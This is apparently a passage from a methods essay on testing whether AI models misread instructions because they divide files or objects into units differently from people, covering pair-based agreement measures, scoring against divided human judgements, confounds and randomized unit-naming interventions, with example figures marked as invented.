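Before running the test, the tester writes down the target expected under each division. *DecoyCount* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) did something similar for counting, recording in advance the wrong numbers that each picture might lead a model to give. The test includes 221 pictures in which groups, containers or parts could lead a model to count the wrong unit. On these pictures, 66% of the models' wrong answers matched a predicted number. That figure is probably inflated, because the researchers kept a picture only if at least one of three models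 had already given a predicted wrong answer. Even so, an error that matches a prediction is much better evidence that a model used the wrong unit than the mere fact that it made an error.

### Asking people, then asking the model

At least ten people carry out each instruction, using the same listing or picture as the model. A separate group answers questions about what counts as one photo, fork or meeting, because thinking about the units might change how people read the instruction.

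In *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers*, Adeli, Ahn and colleagues (2026) showed 72 students photographs with two dots on them and asked whether both dots were on the same object. This question would work well for scenes because people can answer it without naming the object or giving a number. The researchers removed photographs in which the intended object was ambiguous, and Ding and colleagues kept only instructions on which all three annotators agreed. A test of mismatches should keep items that people disagree about, because the disagreement is part of the human standard.

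The tester measures the model's division in three ways:

- **Counting:** "How many photos are in this folder?"
- **Pointing:** "List each photo once", or for a picture, "Put one mark on each fork."
- **Same or different:** "Are beach.jpg and beach2.jpg the same photo?"

The tester should ask each question in its own session, without the instruction, and turn off any memory the agent keeps between sessions, because asking a question can change behaviour. In PhysCount, one model scored much higher when it was asked related questions together. Numbers in a prompt can also affect a count. In one case from *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026), GPT-4o found one error in a passage when the prompt gave no number, but six when the prompt suggested six.

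The model's answers may not fit any single way of dividing things into objects. It might label A and B the same photo, and B and C the same photo, but A and C different photos. It might also count three photos and then list six. The tester should report how often this happens and leave those items out of the main comparison, since they don't show which unit the model uses.

### Comparing two divisions

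The model's same-or-different answers for all 15 pairs of names in the folder show how it groups the names. The Rand index is one way to compare this grouping with people's. It is the share of pairs on which the two groupings agree, whether both put the pair together or both keep it apart.

The Rand index can make a poor match look good, because most pairs of things are different things. A model that treats all six names as separate photos agrees with people who count files on 12 of the 15 pairs, or 80%, even though it has missed every link. *LINSCAN* (2024) notes that the index tends to be higher when the groups are smaller, however similar the two divisions are. The adjusted Rand index corrects for the agreement one would expect by chance:

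adjusted Rand index = (S − E) ÷ [(P + M) ÷ 2 − E]

E = P × M ÷ N

Here P is the number of pairs that people group together, M is the number the model groups together, and S is the number both group together. N is the number of all possible pairs. E is the S we would expect if the groups kept their sizes but had random members. *Drift to Remember* (2024) gives an equivalent formula in terms of group sizes.

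Suppose people treat each of the three pairs of linked names as one photo, so P = 3. The model recognises that the two beach names lead to one photo and the two dunes names lead to another, but it treats cliff.jpg and cliff2.jpg as two photos.

- M = 2, S = 2 and N = 15.
- E = 3 × 2 ÷ 15 = 0.4.
- The adjusted Rand index is (2 − 0.4) ÷ (2.5 − 0.4) = 1.6 ÷ 2.1, or about 0.76.

For the model that treats all six names as separate photos, the adjusted Rand index is 0, while the ordinary Rand index would be 14/15, or 0.93. An adjusted score of 1 means the divisions are identical, and a score around 0 means they agree no more than chance would predict. If both people and the model keep everything apart, as they should with the twin folder, the adjusted formula gives 0 ÷ 0, which the tester should count as a perfect match.

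The adjusted Rand index doesn't show whether a difference matters for the instruction. The model that missed the cliff link is still expected to copy the right photos, because it links both beach names to one photo and counts the cliff as the next. A model that missed only the beach link would also score 0.76, but it is expected to copy the beach twice. The index can still describe how far apart two divisions are, but an item should count as mismatched only if the divisions predict different targets.

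### Scoring the target apart from the skill

The model then receives the instruction in a new session, with a fresh copy of the folder. The tester records which files the model tried to copy and traces each name to its real location. If the model chose the beach and cliff files but mistyped the name of the Album folder, it read the instruction correctly but failed to carry it out. Zhao and colleagues separated reaching from lifting for the same reason.

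Checking only the final result can be misleading. *Same Goal, Different Words* (Abbas, Seraj and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that had to place a cube behind a bowl. The robot moved the bowl instead, which left the cube behind the bowl and would have passed the check. The tester therefore needs to record which object moved as well as where everything ended up.

It also helps to record whether the model selected too much or too little, because only errors in the direction predicted by the model's measured division of objects would support the hypothesis. *SplatScout* (2026) records this for a system that finds parts of objects in 3D scenes. In 51 failed searches for a part, the system selected too much 16 times, such as a whole cabinet instead of a drawer, and too little 23 times. Some of these errors came from the way the system represents small parts in 3D, so an incomplete selection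 doesn't always mean it chose the wrong part.

### Scoring against people who disagree

Suppose 20 people carry out the instruction about the folder, and 14 copy the beach and the cliff while six copy both beach names. Suppose also that a model runs the task 20 times and copies the beach and the cliff every time.

One way to compare these results is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares. People chose the first target 70% of the time and the second 30%, while the model always chose the first. The distance is (0.3 + 0.3) ÷ 2, or 0.3, on a scale from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for no overlap.

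This distance needs a human baseline. In *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025), models and people labelled political speeches, and the models' combined labels were 0.49 away from people's. That sounds poor, but when the researchers split the people into two groups, the groups were 0.45 apart. The tester can get a similar baseline by repeatedly splitting the people in half at random.

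But the model in the example has a distance of 0.3 even though it did what most users would want every time, so a better score for actions is the shortfall:

shortfall = share of people who chose the most popular target − share who chose the model's target

In the example, copying the beach and the cliff has a shortfall of 0, while copying the beach twice has a shortfall of 0.7 − 0.3, or 0.4. If people had split 19 to 1, the same mistake would have a shortfall of 0.9. If they had split evenly, neither choice would count as a mistake.

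For a simpler analysis, the tester can label each action as correct or misread, but only for items on which at least 90% of people choose the same target. Ideally, one group's answers would determine that target, and the tester would score the other people the same way as the model to show how often people misread the same instructions.

### An invented result

Suppose the test has 200 items on which people agree, not counting the twins. The figures here are invented.

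| | Items | Misread | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatched | 60 | 36 | 60% |
| Matched | 140 | 14 | 10% |
| Total | 200 | 50 | 25% |

The model misreads 36 of the 60 mismatched items, or 60%, compared with 10% of the matched items. At the matched rate, it would have misread only 6 of those 60. So 30 of the 50 total misreadings are beyond what the matched rate predicts. The other 20 probably have other causes, even if the hypothesis is right.

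If the items are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 37 to 63 points. It would probably be wider if the 200 items came from only 20 folders, because a model that misunderstands a folder may get several instructions about it wrong.

This result doesn't show that mismatches cause misreadings, because something else could cause both. Suppose 75 of the items involve cluttered folders with long, confusing names. The same 200 items could divide like this:

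| | Mismatched items misread | Matched items misread |
|---|---|---|
| Cluttered folders | 36 of 54 (67%) | 14 of 21 (67%) |
| Clear folders | 0 of 6 (0%) | 0 of 119 (0%) |

The totals are the same as before, but in cluttered folders the model misreads instructions equally often whether or not it divides the folders as people do. Clutter makes both mismatches and misreadings more common, which creates the 50-point difference.

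The twins would help to show whether clutter causes the errors, because if it does, the model should also misread instructions about cluttered folders in which names and files agree. The tester can also check whether people who have to answer quickly make mistakes on the same items as the model. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) describes a score for this overlap that corrects for the amount expected from the accuracy of the people and the model alone. A high score would suggest that some items are simply hard. But the tester can't check every feature that might make an item hard, so a stronger test has to change the model's unit directly.

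### Naming the unit

The tester randomly chooses half of the mismatched items and half of the matched items, then adds a sentence to their instructions that names the unit. The other instructions get an equally long restatement that doesn't. For the folder, the two versions could be:

- **Unit named:** "Two names for the same file count as one photo."
- **Restatement:** "Please copy the first two photos into that folder now."

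Because chance decides which items get which sentence, clutter and other sources of difficulty should be about equally common in both halves.

The sentences need to be the same length and in the same place, because wording alone can affect how well models follow instructions. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) told nine models to answer in an exact number of words. The models complied 54.9% of the time with a short instruction and 48.2% with a longer one with the same meaning. When the number came later in the sentence, they complied 36.7% of the time.

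There is already some evidence that naming the unit helps with counting. The table shows how often two models counted correctly in the DecoyCount pictures where it is easy to count the wrong unit.

| Added instruction | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 34% |
| A general reminder to count carefully | 33% | 35% |
| Advice about a different kind of mistake | 34% | 35% |
| Advice to use the requested unit | 63% | 42% |

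General reminders and irrelevant advice made little difference, so the improvement must come mainly from the content of the advice about units. The effect was large for GPT-6 Astra. But Zhang and colleagues didn't separately measure how each model divided the pictures, and the models answered only with numbers, so the result doesn't show that the same advice would change what a model deletes or picks up.

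In the proposed test, the hypothesis predicts a pattern like this one, which is also invented:

| | With restatement | With unit named |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatched items misread | 18 of 30 (60%) | 5 of 30 (17%) |
| Matched items misread | 7 of 70 (10%) | 6 of 70 (9%) |

Naming the unit prevents most of the misreadings on mismatched items and hardly affects the others. The 43-point drop is imprecise because there are only 30 mismatched items in each group, and its 95% confidence interval is about 21 to 65 points. Since a model starts each session afresh, the tester could run every item with both sentences to get a more precise result.

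The tester should also compare proportional drops, because a rate of 10% can't fall by 43 points. If the sentence halved both rates, to 30% and 5%, it may just have made the whole request clearer.

A further version names the unit that people don't use, such as "Every name in the folder listing counts as one photo." If the model would normally copy the beach and the cliff but now copies the beach twice, the unit affects its choice of target. A sentence that only made the model more careful wouldn't cause that change.

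### Results for and against the hypothesis

A sentence that names the unit may not change how the model divides the folder. To check, the tester adds the same sentence to the counting question in another session and sees whether the count drops from six to three.

| Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The count changes, and misreadings fall mainly on mismatched items | The hypothesis is right for this task |
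| The count changes, but misreadings are as common as before | The hypothesis is wrong for this task |
| The count doesn't change | Nothing either way, because the sentence didn't work |
| The restatement helps as much as naming the unit | Extra wording helps, whatever it is about |
| Misreadings are equally common on matched and mismatched items | The hypothesis is wrong for this task |
| The model's errors don't match the targets its division predicts | Something else causes the errors |

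Results that count against the hypothesis need enough items behind them. With 10 mismatched items, a tester could easily miss a real effect.

One objection to the second result in the table is that the model's answers to counting questions may not reveal the units it uses when it acts. This is a reasonable concern, since answers and actions can differ. In ROSE, when Qwen3.6-Plus correctly answered that a region contained no odd pictures, it still clicked on something or gave another wrong response over 80% of the time. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) reports that a robot may locate an object that has moved but still reach for the object's usual place, much like the robots that kept fetching the original object after the request changed.

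But someone could use this objection to defend the hypothesis against almost any result, unless the tester also measures the model's units through an action. For the folder, the tester could give a harmless instruction such as "Create one empty text file for each photo." A model that counts names should create six text files, and a model that counts files should create three. If the model creates three but still copies the beach photo twice, a difference in units doesn't explain the error.

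### Using more than one wording

Even a clear result may depend on the exact wording of the instructions. Abbas and colleagues gave three robot models the same tasks from the same starting positions, but described each goal in different ways. The robots succeeded in 20 of 24 runs when the instruction described the mustard as being to the right of a box, but in 2 of 24 when it described the box as being to the left of the mustard. In another scene, the effects for different goals went in opposite directions and cancelled out in the average.

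Wording also affects answers to questions about units. When Zhang and colleagues changed "are there" to "are visible" in their counting questions, Gemini 3.8 Flash corrected 246 wrong answers but missed 135 questions it had previously answered correctly. Some of these changes may be reasonable, because "visible" can change which things a person would count.

The tester should write several versions each of the instruction, the sentence that names the unit, and the restatement, and ask people whether the versions of each mean the same thing. The report should give the results for each version alongside the average. If naming the unit reduces misreadings in only one version out of five, the effect probably comes from the wording of that version rather than from the unit it names. To count as an effect, naming the unit should also change the results more than switching between versions with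 the same meaning does. Jin and colleagues used a similar standard for robots, counting a movement as changed only if the change was larger than 95% of those caused by paraphrases.
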